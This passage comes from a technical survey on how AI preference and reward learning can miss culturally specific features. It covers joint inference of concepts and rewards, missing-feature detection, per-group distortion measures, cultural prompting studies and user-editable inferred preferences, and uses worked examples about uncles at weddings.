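| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

Accuracy on similar data hardly changes from row to row, so a developer who tested only on such data would miss most of the problem. The correlation in the original dataset was 0.63. The reward models received the full text of each answer, so they could in principle have learned to tell the two qualities apart, whereas a learner with a fixed feature list that omits one of them could not.

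Kobalczyk and van der Schaar also warn that people who write their own questions for a chatbot choose the situations in which they reveal their preferences. If one group asks mostly about medicine and another mostly about cooking, a difference in topics can look like a difference in values. They therefore recommend estimating effects for subgroups as well as the whole population.

### Inferring concepts and values together

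In their 2023 paper on concept alignment, Rane and colleagues imagine Alice, who wants coffee from a bakery in a closed courtyard. She could get there through an unlocked building but doesn't know it is unlocked, so she goes to a fast-food restaurant instead. An observer who assumes she knows the building is unlocked concludes that she prefers fast food. A learner that is uncertain about a person's concepts can instead try to infer them along with the rewards.

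Rane and colleagues call a person's simplified picture of a task a construal. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning asks which reward R best explains a route ζ, on the assumption that the person knows how the world works. Their version considers combinations of a reward and a construal T̃:

P(R, T̃ | ζ) ∝ P(ζ | R, T̃) × P(R, T̃)

The test used three grid worlds with blue blocks as obstacles. Some blocks had light-blue notches that a traveller could walk through. One simulated traveller preferred a pink goal but didn't understand notches. In two of the three grids, this traveller couldn't find a way to the pink goal and went to a yellow one. The ordinary method inferred, confidently and wrongly, that the traveller preferred yellow. The joint method correctly inferred that the traveller preferred pink and didn't understand notches.

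A hundred people then watched replays of four travellers and made the same judgements. In the difficult case, 70% correctly said that the traveller preferred pink, compared with 98% or 99% in the other three. People's judgements of the rewards correlated at 0.970 with the joint method's and 0.757 with the ordinary method's, but each correlation was calculated from only four points, one for each traveller. The instructions also told participants that travellers might not be paying attention to the notches, and the program had the two construals built in. The study therefore shows that people and programs can choose between construals they are given, but not that they can discover one that nobody has thought of.

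Rane and colleagues also give a mathematical limit on the harm from ignoring construals, based on earlier work:

performance gap ≤ γ × R_max/(1 − γ)² × D

Here γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count, R_max is the largest reward, and D measures how far the person's beliefs about the effects of a move can be from the truth. If someone mistakes a passable notch for a wall, D is 2. With γ = 0.9 and R_max = 1, the limit is 180. But total rewards in such a world lie between −10 and 10, so no two ways of behaving can differ by more than 20. The formula shows which factors raise the risk, but its limit is too high to be useful for a misunderstanding this complete.

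Theory is more helpful when the misunderstandings are small. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) shows that the upper bound on the error in the inferred rewards grows only in proportion to the error in the person's beliefs about what actions do. The bound grows in the same way with the person's short-sightedness. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives necessary and sufficient conditions for a wrong model of behaviour to still lead to accurate rewards.

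All of this concerns wrong assumptions about how people act or what they believe, as when a neighbour thinks his laptop is waterproof. A merged category is a different problem, since the calendar user may know everything about both uncles. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) gives a closer example. A simulated person considers only routes that finish at the goal, because "goal" can mean "end" to people. The robot treats the goal as one feature among several, so it also considers routes that finish elsewhere. It then takes finishing at the goal as evidence about the goal's weight, though the person never considered finishing anywhere else.

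An auditor could still borrow the idea of joint inference and treat "one uncle feature" and "two uncle features" as rival hypotheses. The difference in log loss, 0.072, is the average evidence per choice. After 50 choices it adds up to 3.6, which multiplies the odds of the split against the merged version by about e^3.6, or 37, if the weights under each hypothesis are known. This requires records that show which uncle gave each party, and somebody must already have proposed the split.

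### Detecting that no feature fits

If nobody has proposed the right feature, the learner can at least check whether the existing ones explain the person's behaviour. Bobu and colleagues' 2020 method estimates β together with the weights. They had 12 people guide a robot arm as it carried a coffee cup. The robot had features for efficiency, distance to the table and distance from a laptop. When people kept the cup away from the laptop, ten of the 12 demonstrations gave high confidence in the right feature. When they kept it away from their own bodies, which the robot had no feature for, confidence was correctly low for every set of weights.

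The method failed for some demonstrations when the person started in a different position. Some routes that avoided the person's body also happened to avoid the laptop, and the robot inferred with high confidence that the person was protecting the laptop. Correlation with a known feature can therefore hide a missing one, as it did for the father's presents. The robot also made the opposite error when people were keeping the cup close to the table. They lowered the cup gradually, but the robot's formula favoured lowering it at once, so their demonstrations looked noisy even though the feature was on the list.

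In a further study, 12 people corrected the robot arm by pushing it. The robot compared each push with the smallest push that would have changed its known features by the same amount, and learned less from pushes that looked inefficient. When a correction concerned a missing feature, this method significantly reduced regret, the shortfall from the behaviour the person wanted. It made no significant difference when the robot already knew the feature. The robot did better by largely ignoring corrections it couldn't explain, which kept it from inferring false preferences but didn't teach it what the person wanted. A low β also doesn't show whether a feature is missing or the model of how people make mistakes is wrong.

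Siththaranjan and colleagues take a different approach and estimate a whole distribution of values for each option instead of a single score. They then calculate

r² = variance between options / (variance between options + average variance within an option)

A low r² suggests that something outside the model's inputs affects the choices. One test used comparisons of chatbot answers in which some people had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. One version of the method gave an r² of 0.89 for the helpfulness data, 0.77 for the harmlessness data and 0.53 for both together. Another version gave 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. Because 0.53 came from the mixed data in one version and from the harmlessness data alone in the other, an auditor needs a comparison and can't rely on a fixed threshold. The variances of individual options may be more useful. "Uncle" should have a larger variance than "friend",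 so the auditor would know where to start asking questions.

In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) look for listed features that people may or may not care about, judging from their demonstrations. If the distance from a laptop varies widely between demonstrations, the person may not care about it or may have been concentrating on keeping a cup upright. The robot says which features it is unsure about and asks for new demonstrations. Merker and colleagues' follow-up, *Asking Smarter Questions*, has the robot ask people to compare routes instead. In simulation, this beat the standard method by up to 30.8% when the robot could ask only a few questions.

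Both methods start from a given list of features and use a language model to judge which ones are relevant, so neither can detect that "presents" is missing. The follow-up may even make a missing feature harder to detect, because the robot tells people which features to focus on and then calculates as if nothing else had influenced their answers. If the owner picks a route because it spares the bowl, the robot will attribute her choice to whichever feature it had asked about.

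### Measuring the distortion for each group

To measure the distortion on real data, the auditor needs a set of choices from each group and two feature lists, the language model's and the one that members of the group wrote before seeing it. The auditor fits weights to some of the group's choices and calculates the log loss on the rest:

distortion = log loss with the model's features − log loss with the model's and the group's features together

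The second term uses both lists, so it measures what the group's features add without penalizing the group for features it forgot to mention. The auditor should fit the weights separately for each group, or a difference in values will look like a difference in categories. People from the group should score the options on every feature, since a model may name a feature correctly but score it wrongly. The test choices should come from people and scenes that weren't used to fit the weights. To check whether the improvement comes only from having more features, the auditor can repeat the calculation with another group's list.

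Suppose a Hindi-speaking group has the calendar user's preferences, while an English-speaking group values all uncles alike. Separate uncle features then reduce log loss by 0.072 for the Hindi speakers but not at all for the English speakers. If the groups were equal in size, the average reduction would be 0.036, even though a single uncle feature worsens predictions only for the Hindi speakers. The improvement has a standard deviation of about 0.37 across choices, so the auditor would need roughly 200 independent choices for an 80% chance of detecting the 0.072 improvement. That is far fewer than the loop test required, because these records show which uncle gave each party.

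Prediction alone is not enough. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) describes learned rewards that predict held-back choices well but lead to bad behaviour once a system acts on them, because the system's actions bring about situations that were rare in the data. The auditor should therefore measure regret too, including in scenes where the categories come apart. The calendar assistant, with its fitted weight of 1.57, shows how much the choice of scenes matters:

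| Test choices | Log loss, merged | Log loss, split | Average regret, merged | Average regret, split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% father's elder brother | 0.654 | 0.582 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 80% mother's brother | 0.812 | 0.582 | 0.8 | 0 |

In the second row, the merged feature predicts worse than guessing at random, and the assistant makes the wrong recommendation four times in five.

Calculating regret requires knowing the person's true values, which we know here only because the example is invented. In simulations, the researchers define those values, so 1 minus the normalised reward in *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* is the regret as a share of the worst possible regret. With real people, the auditor can have one system recommend options using the model's features and another using both lists, then ask members of the group which recommendation they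 prefer without saying which system made each one. The descriptions of the options should be equally plain, because people may otherwise choose the better-written one, and should include details such as which uncle is giving the party.

None of the studies discussed so far covers this whole chain. Wynn and colleagues link people's similarity judgements to how well a learner picks up their values, but only for one population. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar argue that effects differ by subgroup, but their groups are simulated. Participants corrected robots in the studies by Bobu and colleagues and in the FLEX study, but they were teaching preferences that the researchers had chosen. The figure of 0.072 also comes from invented preferences, so it illustrates the calculation and isn't an estimate for Hindi speakers.

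## Choosing and checking corrections

An auditor who has measured a distortion usually knows which group the system serves badly, but not which feature is missing. The auditor should ask the people concerned which features matter to them before rewording the model's prompt, even though asking takes longer, because people who have read the model's list can no longer say what they would have written without it.

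### Asking people before they see the model's list

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, had 410 people label quotations from community conversations in New York and Boston, using a fixed list of themes. Some of them saw labels suggested by GPT-4 or Llama 3.1 70B, and they adopted these so often that the overall distribution of labels changed. The models looked significantly better when scored against labels from people who had seen suggestions than against labels from people who had worked without them. The suggestions didn't save time. People who saw them spent 66 to 91 seconds on a New York quotation, compared with 54 for people who didn't, though part of the extra time went to answering a question about how good the suggestions were.

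These people chose from themes that someone else had written. Schroeder and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Choi and colleagues that is closer to feature proposal. In that study, analysts who had seen a model's list of topics came up with different topics than analysts who hadn't.

Suggestions can also lead people in one group to describe things more as another group does. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, asked 60 Indians and 58 Americans to write in English about topics such as their favourite food and festival. About half of them got suggestions from GPT-4o as they typed. The Indians who got suggestions wrote more like the Americans, and described their own food and festivals more as a Western outsider would. An auditor who collected feature lists from people while a model offered them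 suggestions would find a smaller mismatch than exists.

Unaided lists have gaps too, since people forget to mention the obvious. The auditor can therefore show people the model's list in a second round and ask what they would add to their own. Features from the second round can go into the system, but they are not evidence that the model had found what people care about. The main drawback is the time people must spend. If 30 people each spend two minutes on each of 30 scenes, one group's lists take 30 hours.

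### Giving the model an inventory

Anthropologists and linguists have already described some domains in detail. An auditor can give the model the distinctions they have recorded among relatives, such as generation, relative age and side of the family, and ask which ones matter in each scene. The model then only has to select distinctions, which models do much better than producing them. This takes almost no effort where a list of distinctions already exists. The closest evidence that it works comes from medicine, where seeing physicians' criteria for similar questions helped Qwen3-14B miss fewer criteria.

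A result from September 2026 seems to count against the idea. In *DiSCo*, Arora, Saraogi and colleagues (2026) gave six models 304 everyday questions about food, family and leisure. Each question had four reasonable answers, each from a different place in a set of 12. With no information about the user, the models chose British and American answers about 35% of the time, compared with 17% for an even spread. Adding a sentence of cultural background for every answer hardly changed the models' choices.

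Arora and colleagues take this as evidence that prompting can't remove the bias. But the added sentences described all four answers equally and gave no information about who was asking, so they gave the models little basis for choosing differently. An inventory needs to be linked to the user, so a designer could ask the model in the prompt which distinctions this family makes, and let it answer that it doesn't know and should ask the family.

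An inventory can also make the feature list too long. Six yes/no distinctions define 64 kinds of relative, and a family has too few weddings for an assistant to learn a separate weight for each kind. Giving each distinction one weight requires only six weights, but assumes that the distinctions' effects add up. An inventory can also miss relevant features, as an inventory of office equipment would miss the laptop owner's father.

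### Prompting in other languages or for a named culture

Many developers will first try telling the model where the user comes from, because it takes only one sentence. According to the review *Prompt Engineering Techniques for Mitigating Cultural Bias Against Arabs and Muslims* (2025), Tao and colleagues found in 2024 that naming a country brought the answers of GPT-4 and its successors closer to that country's survey results for 71% to 81% of the countries and territories tested. Eren and Cook (2026), in *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models*, found similar benefits in models with downloadable weights. They also found that a program searching for better prompts often improved on those written by people.

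Naming the culture also works better than switching language. When asked in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is, GPT-4o answers "orange", but when asked about pumpkins in Japan, it correctly answers "green". Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues (2025) use this example in *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* to show that a model can know something about a culture without using it. They compared English questions that included the sentence "I live in" and a country with the same questions translated into Turkish, Russian, French or Bengali. Models usually scored more than 10 percentage points higher on the questions that named the country.

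The benefit varies greatly between countries, however. *The American Ghost in the Machine* (2025) gives the distance between models' answers and survey answers from several countries, where a lower number means a closer match:

| Country | GPT-5, no country named | GPT-5, country named | DeepSeek V3.1, no country named | DeepSeek V3.1, country named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 187 | 128 | 168 | 81 |
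| China | 237 | 181 | 258 | 180 |
| France | 205 | 159 | 153 | 209 |
| Japan | 255 | 253 | 252 | 98 |
| Iran | 202 | 203 | 154 | 126 |

The Japanese instruction helped DeepSeek a great deal but GPT-5 hardly at all, and the French instruction made DeepSeek worse. Oddly, the Iranian instruction brought GPT-5 to within 84 of the Chinese answers, much closer than the Chinese instruction did.

The instructions also help some cultures less than others. When Arora and colleagues named the user's location and asked for a locally appropriate choice, the models picked the matching answer 50% to 66% of the time. A model that always complied would have favoured no culture over another. All six models favoured answers from Britain, the United States, South Korea and China over those from Ethiopia, Northern Nigeria and Assam, and they did so more strongly than without the instruction. For Claude Haiku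 4.5, the gap grew from 0.110 to 0.180.

The best test on recent models is *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026). It used a survey in which more than 25,000 people in 90 societies had rated 150 scenarios, such as flirting or reading a newspaper in various places. GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro estimated each society's average rating. The models predicted differences between societies that were, on average, less than half as large as the real ones. They were also poor at predicting which societies would be stricter about a given scenario, with average correlations between 0.23 and 0.33.

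For 16 societies, prompting in the local language restored between 22% and 69% of the missing variation. But when the researchers tried four languages on each of four societies, the extra variation followed the real differences more closely in only two of the models. None of the models reproduced the difference between Algeria and Saudi Arabia in either English or Arabic, and prompt language is an especially poor guide there because the two countries share a language.

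Stereotypes are a further risk. A model told to write for a Bengali family is being asked for what is typical of such families, and it may return to the same few associations each time. Veselovsky and colleagues had models write 24 kinds of short story 30 times each. Naming the country made the stories more alike, clearly in Google's Gemma 2 models but barely in GPT-4o. A model that compared the stories also judged those written with the country named to be more stereotyped. Having a model filter out the stereotypes would probably remove genuine distinctions as well, because *Cultural (In)Competence* (2026) finds that models overdetect stereotypes in American, Dutch and Chinese contexts.

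An auditor also should not assume that every model starts from an American position. When Eriksson and colleagues named no society, the models' answers were generally closest to what the same models predicted for the United States, though not especially close to what Americans had said. But *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding* (2026) reports that adding "I am from [country]" changed the answers of one Qwen and one Gemma model most often when the country was the United States, and those of Gemini 3.1 most often when it was China.

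These studies measured ratings, choices and stories, so they don't show how well cultural prompts work for proposing features. The prompts may still be an easy way to get candidate features. An auditor can pool the lists the model gives for each language and background. If a suggestion appears only when the prompt names a culture, people from that culture need to check it before it gets a weight.

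### Letting people edit what the system has inferred

A system can also show people what it has learned about them. The system in *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) proposes features, learns weights from choices and describes the weights in plain English for the user to correct.

To find features, the system takes 100 pairs of options, such as two films, and has Qwen3-32B give five reasons why someone might choose each option. Qwen groups the thousand reasons into themes and the themes into 10 or 15 features, each with a low and a high end. "Emotional depth", for instance, runs from *Meet the Spartans* to *The Color Purple*. Qwen then compares options in pairs on every feature, in both orders, and the system discards verdicts that change with the order. A noisy-choice model turns the remaining verdicts into a score for each option. A regression then finds the direction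 in embedding space that best predicts each feature's scores, so the system can score new options without asking Qwen again.

Each choice between two options now comes down to ten numbers, one for each feature. After a choice, the system shows the three features on which the options differed most, in statements such as "You prioritize moral integrity" or "You aren't into action intensity". In one version, the user can affirm or remove each statement. In another, the user can move it to any of five levels, from "prefer to skip" to "love" for films. The system averages these responses into a target θ̄ and chooses the weights θ that minimise

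−Σ log P(observed choice) + (λ/2)|θ|² + (μ/2)|θ − θ̄|²

The first term favours weights that explain the choices, the second keeps them small, and the third pulls them towards what the user said. μ sets how much the edits count compared with the choices. A removed statement counts as zero in the average, so if a feature appears four times with a value of 1 and the user removes it twice, its target is 0.5 before the system rescales it.

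Wojtowicz and colleagues tested the system on 450 people judging moral dilemmas and 449 people choosing films. Everyone made 20 choices, and a third of each group saw no statements. For these people, the named features predicted left-out choices better than ten random directions did, by 8.1 percentage points for dilemmas and 6.8 for films. They also did at least as well as the ten unnamed directions along which the options varied most, so using readable features did not reduce accuracy compared with using the same number of these unreadable ones.

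The effect of editing was less consistent. This table compares weights learned with and without the edits, using the same features:

| Task | Kind of edit | Accuracy gain, tuned settings | Accuracy gain, live settings | Preference for edited summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dilemmas | Affirm or remove | +4.5 | +1.8 | +0.47 |
| Dilemmas | Choose a level | +2.3 | +1.1 (not significant) | +0.64 |
| Films | Affirm or remove | −0.7 (not significant) | +0.1 (not significant) | +1.07 |
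| Films | Choose a level | +2.6 | +0.5 (not significant) | +1.37 |

The gains are in percentage points. The last column comes from a six-point scale on which positive numbers mean people preferred the summary that used the edits. The researchers chose μ and λ for the tuned settings afterwards, using other participants' data. People saw summaries made with the live settings, so the live column is the fairer comparison. They significantly preferred the edited summary in all four cases, but the edits significantly improved prediction in only one. The preference isn't very surprising, because the edited summary repeats what the person has just told the system.

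Edits helped most after only a few choices, and helped less as choices accumulated. People could edit only the weights and couldn't rename, split or add features. The features for dilemmas were moral integrity, social harmony, informality, tradition adherence, efficiency, privacy, financial prudence, decisiveness, creativity and structure preference. Surprisingly for moral dilemmas, none of them is about harm, fairness or duty to one's parents. The researchers had picked the ten features from a longer list by how much the options varied on them, rather than by how much people cared about them. Someone who chose an option out of duty to her mother might see "You prioritize social harmony" and be able to remove it, but not to replace it with her actual reason.

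Wojtowicz and colleagues acknowledge that the features may inherit biases from Qwen and that they didn't compare the features with an outside classification. An editing screen would do more to address those biases if it also offered "none of these", "this combines things I treat differently" and an empty text box. The second option would also be useful in FLEX, which can widen a feature but not narrow it.

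### When a model drafts and a person approves

People can say more in an interview. For *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) had GPT-4 interview a sample of 500 Americans representative by age, sex and political affiliation. Participants said what a chatbot should consider when answering one of three difficult questions, such as one from a Christian girl considering an abortion. If they replied with a slogan, GPT-4 asked about choices they had made and what they had attended to. It then drafted a "values card" with a title, a short summary and a list of things to attend to. The participant could edit the card until satisfied.

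Of the participants, 97% ended up with a card, and 89.1% felt well represented. The process took a median of 15 minutes and used about 35,000 tokens per person. Removing duplicates left 85 distinct values. Interviews like these can split categories that a questionnaire would merge. For example, "honesty" can become one card about admitting the limits of one's evidence, another about avoiding misunderstanding and a third about being true to oneself.

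Participants approved the final wording, but GPT-4 had asked the questions and written the draft. The format also excludes some kinds of answer. Klingefjord and colleagues define values as things people attend to for their own sake when they choose, as opposed to rules or goals. One of their illustrations places the rule "Follow the word of the religious leader" beside a criterion about finding people with more "wisdom and life experience". A believer might approve the criterion, but a religious leader's authority need not come from life experience. A chatbot that used the criterion could send the girl to her grandmother instead of her priest.

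Klingefjord and colleagues also showed participants cards that other people had written, some for the same question and some for different ones, and asked them to pick the ones that would be wise to apply. Participants picked 38.2% of the cards from the same question and 38.3% of those from other questions. The researchers take this as a sign that the values generalise, but people would produce the same figures if they approved of well-written cards without checking closely whether they fitted. The 89.1% doesn't show which explanation is right either, because it doesn't separate people who rewrote their card from those who accepted the first draft.

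An auditor can test whether participants' approval corrects the categories by planting mistakes. Suppose a participant has said in her interview that her mother's brothers must be consulted before a wedding. The auditor gives some participants like her an accurate card and others a card that says "consult uncles". Approval is correcting the categories if most of the second group specify the mother's side again, but not if nearly all of them approve the card or change only its style. The auditor should tell participants about the planted mistakes afterwards and let them fix their cards.

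Klingefjord and colleagues point out that the process has not been tested in very different cultures, such as those of Nigeria, China and the United Arab Emirates. They also warn about bias at a later stage, when GPT-4 writes stories about people moving from one value to another and participants judge whether those people became wiser.

### Keeping some features without names

Some distinctions may resist naming, or lose something when a model names them. A learner can keep extra numbers z, such as directions in an embedding, beside the named features φ:

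R = θ·φ + ω·z

Some research on text generation suggests this could help. Veselovsky and colleagues took a model's average internal vector for prompts with cultural context and subtracted its average for prompts without it. Adding the difference while the model wrote made its stories fit the culture, with fewer stereotypes and as much variety as before. *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation* (2026) reports that steering by internal features usually beat an explicit instruction, according to a panel of model judges. Neither study involved learning anyone's preferences, and both methods require access to the model's internals.

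People can't inspect or edit an unnamed feature. It also needs more data, because each extra weight adds error. In ordinary least squares with p normally distributed features and n ratings, estimating the weights increases the prediction error by

noise variance × p/(n − p − 1)

With 200 ratings, ten features add error equal to about 5% of the noise variance, and fifty add about 34%. Unnamed features are worth including only if they explain more than that. Penalizing ω more heavily than θ helps, because the learner then uses z only for what the named features can't explain. If an unnamed feature still gets a large weight, the auditor can show people pairs of options that differ mainly on that feature and ask them what the difference is. Their answers may supply a name, if the difference is in the data.

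The reward models that most chatbot developers use are the extreme case, since none of their features have names. In *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested how well such models, and language models acting as judges, recognise culturally appropriate answers. Their benchmark, CARB, covers ten cultures, each represented by a language, and four areas: everyday knowledge, values, safety and idioms. Each of its 8,576 items has one right answer and three wrong ones, so guessing scores 25%. Language models wrote the right answers from reference material about the culture and the wrong ones from material that didn't match.

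The best judge, Qwen3-235B, scored 76.5% on average, and the best conventional reward model scored 73.0%. Values were the hardest area. To see what the scores depended on, the researchers edited answers about Arabic, Chinese and Spanish culture. Some edits changed the cultural content but kept the culture's name, while others removed the name, translated the answer or rephrased it. The weaker models reacted more to these superficial edits than to the change in content. An unnamed feature can therefore be just a sensitivity to a word such as "Chinese".

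As a remedy, Zhang and colleagues trained judges to write structured criteria before giving a verdict, a method they call Think-as-Locals. The training rewards correct verdicts and criteria that make the correct verdict more probable. On the Arabic, Chinese and Japanese parts of CARB, the score of a 7-billion-parameter model rose from 62.6% to 78.8%, and that of a 32-billion-parameter model from 71.4% to 84.3%. The judges also became less sensitive to superficial edits. But another reasoning method, retrained in a comparable way, reached 75.5% with the smaller model, so much of the gain probably came from the training data. The judges write the criteria themselves, and the reward does not depend on whether anyone in the culture would recognise them, so a wrong reason that leads to the right verdict is also rewarded.

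### Differences within a group and people in several

CARB has one category for Arabic, so it can't represent the difference between Algeria and Saudi Arabia that Eriksson and colleagues' survey found. Dividing by country would only move the problem, because the families within a country differ too. A system can use groups to decide which features to include and still learn each person's weights:

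person's weights = shared part + a part for each group the person belongs to + individual part

The individual part matters more as the person makes more choices, but how quickly this happens depends on how much variation the system assumes within a group. Suppose a group's average weight for visiting the mother's side first is 1. One woman rates ten visits, and her ratings point to a weight of −1, with a noise variance of 1 for each rating. If the system assumes that weights within the group have a variance of 1, its estimate for her is (10 × −1 + 1)/11 = −0.82. If it assumes a variance of only 0.1, the estimate is (10 × −1 + 10 × 1)/20 = 0, which doesn't show that she disagrees with the group, even after ten ratings. Assuming too little variation is a numerical stereotype, and it does harm even when the group's average is right.

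Someone who belongs to two groups can have the features of both. If a woman's own family distinguishes maternal from paternal uncles and her husband's family distinguishes uncles by age, the assistant needs both distinctions, and her choices can set either one's weight to zero. Her weights may also change with the occasion. In interviews for *Fabula* (2026), a study of a storytelling tool developed with writers, one writer of South Asian origin describes having to decide whether to imagine South Asian or American readers of English. Similarly, the woman might put her mother's brothers first at her own family's wedding and the eldest uncle first at her husband's. So the assistant should treat whose wedding it is as part of the situation rather than permanently assign her to one culture.

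Another participant in the *Fabula* interviews thought "someone from the culture itself" should do the evaluation. One person is too few, though, because the auditor couldn't tell that person's habits from the culture's.

### An acceptance test

These corrections all produce candidates, and an auditor needs a rule for deciding which to keep. A reasonable rule is to keep a split, such as "uncle" into "mother's brother" and "father's brother", if it improves held-out prediction for the affected group and members of the group recognise it. Before looking at results, the auditor should write down the split, the group and the smallest improvement worth having.

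The auditor can use the per-group distortion measure for the first half of the rule, with test choices that people made without suggestions from the model. The auditor should also allow for useless splits that pass by chance. If 20 such splits each have a 5% chance of passing, one will pass on average.

Members must do more than agree with a proposed distinction to show that they recognise it. The auditor can give them a few new cases, ask them to sort the cases by the distinction, and then ask whether they would treat the two kinds differently. The auditor should also show them a decoy, a distinction that sounds just as plausible but has no support in anyone's lists or choices. Suppose that 24 of 30 members recognise the real distinction and 12 recognise the decoy, with 15 recognising only the real one and 3 only the decoy. If the two were equally recognisable, a result this lopsided would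 occur less than 1% of the time. If 22 members had recognised the decoy, the 24 would be weak evidence that the real distinction was one members already used.

| Improves prediction | Members recognise it | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | Keep the split |
| yes | no | Look for what it stands in for, and don't show it to users as their reason |
| no | yes | Collect choices where the two kinds come apart, and ask the user in the meantime |
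| no | no | Drop it |

The second row needs care. The assistant may find that families visit uncles with large houses first. House size could be a proxy for age, in which case the auditor should try age instead. It could also be the real reason, which people don't like to admit. The auditor then has to ask whether the families want the assistant to continue the habit, because their past choices don't show this.

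The third row covers distinctions that can matter a great deal but come up too rarely to affect the figures. For example, a family may have just one uncle it would be unforgivable to leave out, and he may have been abroad for every wedding in the data. Asking "Is there anyone you must visit first?" takes the user a few seconds, and the assistant can act on the answer without a weight.

The same test works for one person. The laptop's owner would recognise "things my father gave me" at once. Suppose she chooses between routes of equal length, one of which takes the coffee past the bowl for four seconds, and her weight on seconds near her father's presents is −0.5. She avoids the bowl with probability 0.88, whereas a model with only the old features predicts 0.50. Adding the new feature therefore lowers log loss by an average of 0.33 per choice, so ten choices multiply the odds in its favour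 by about 27.
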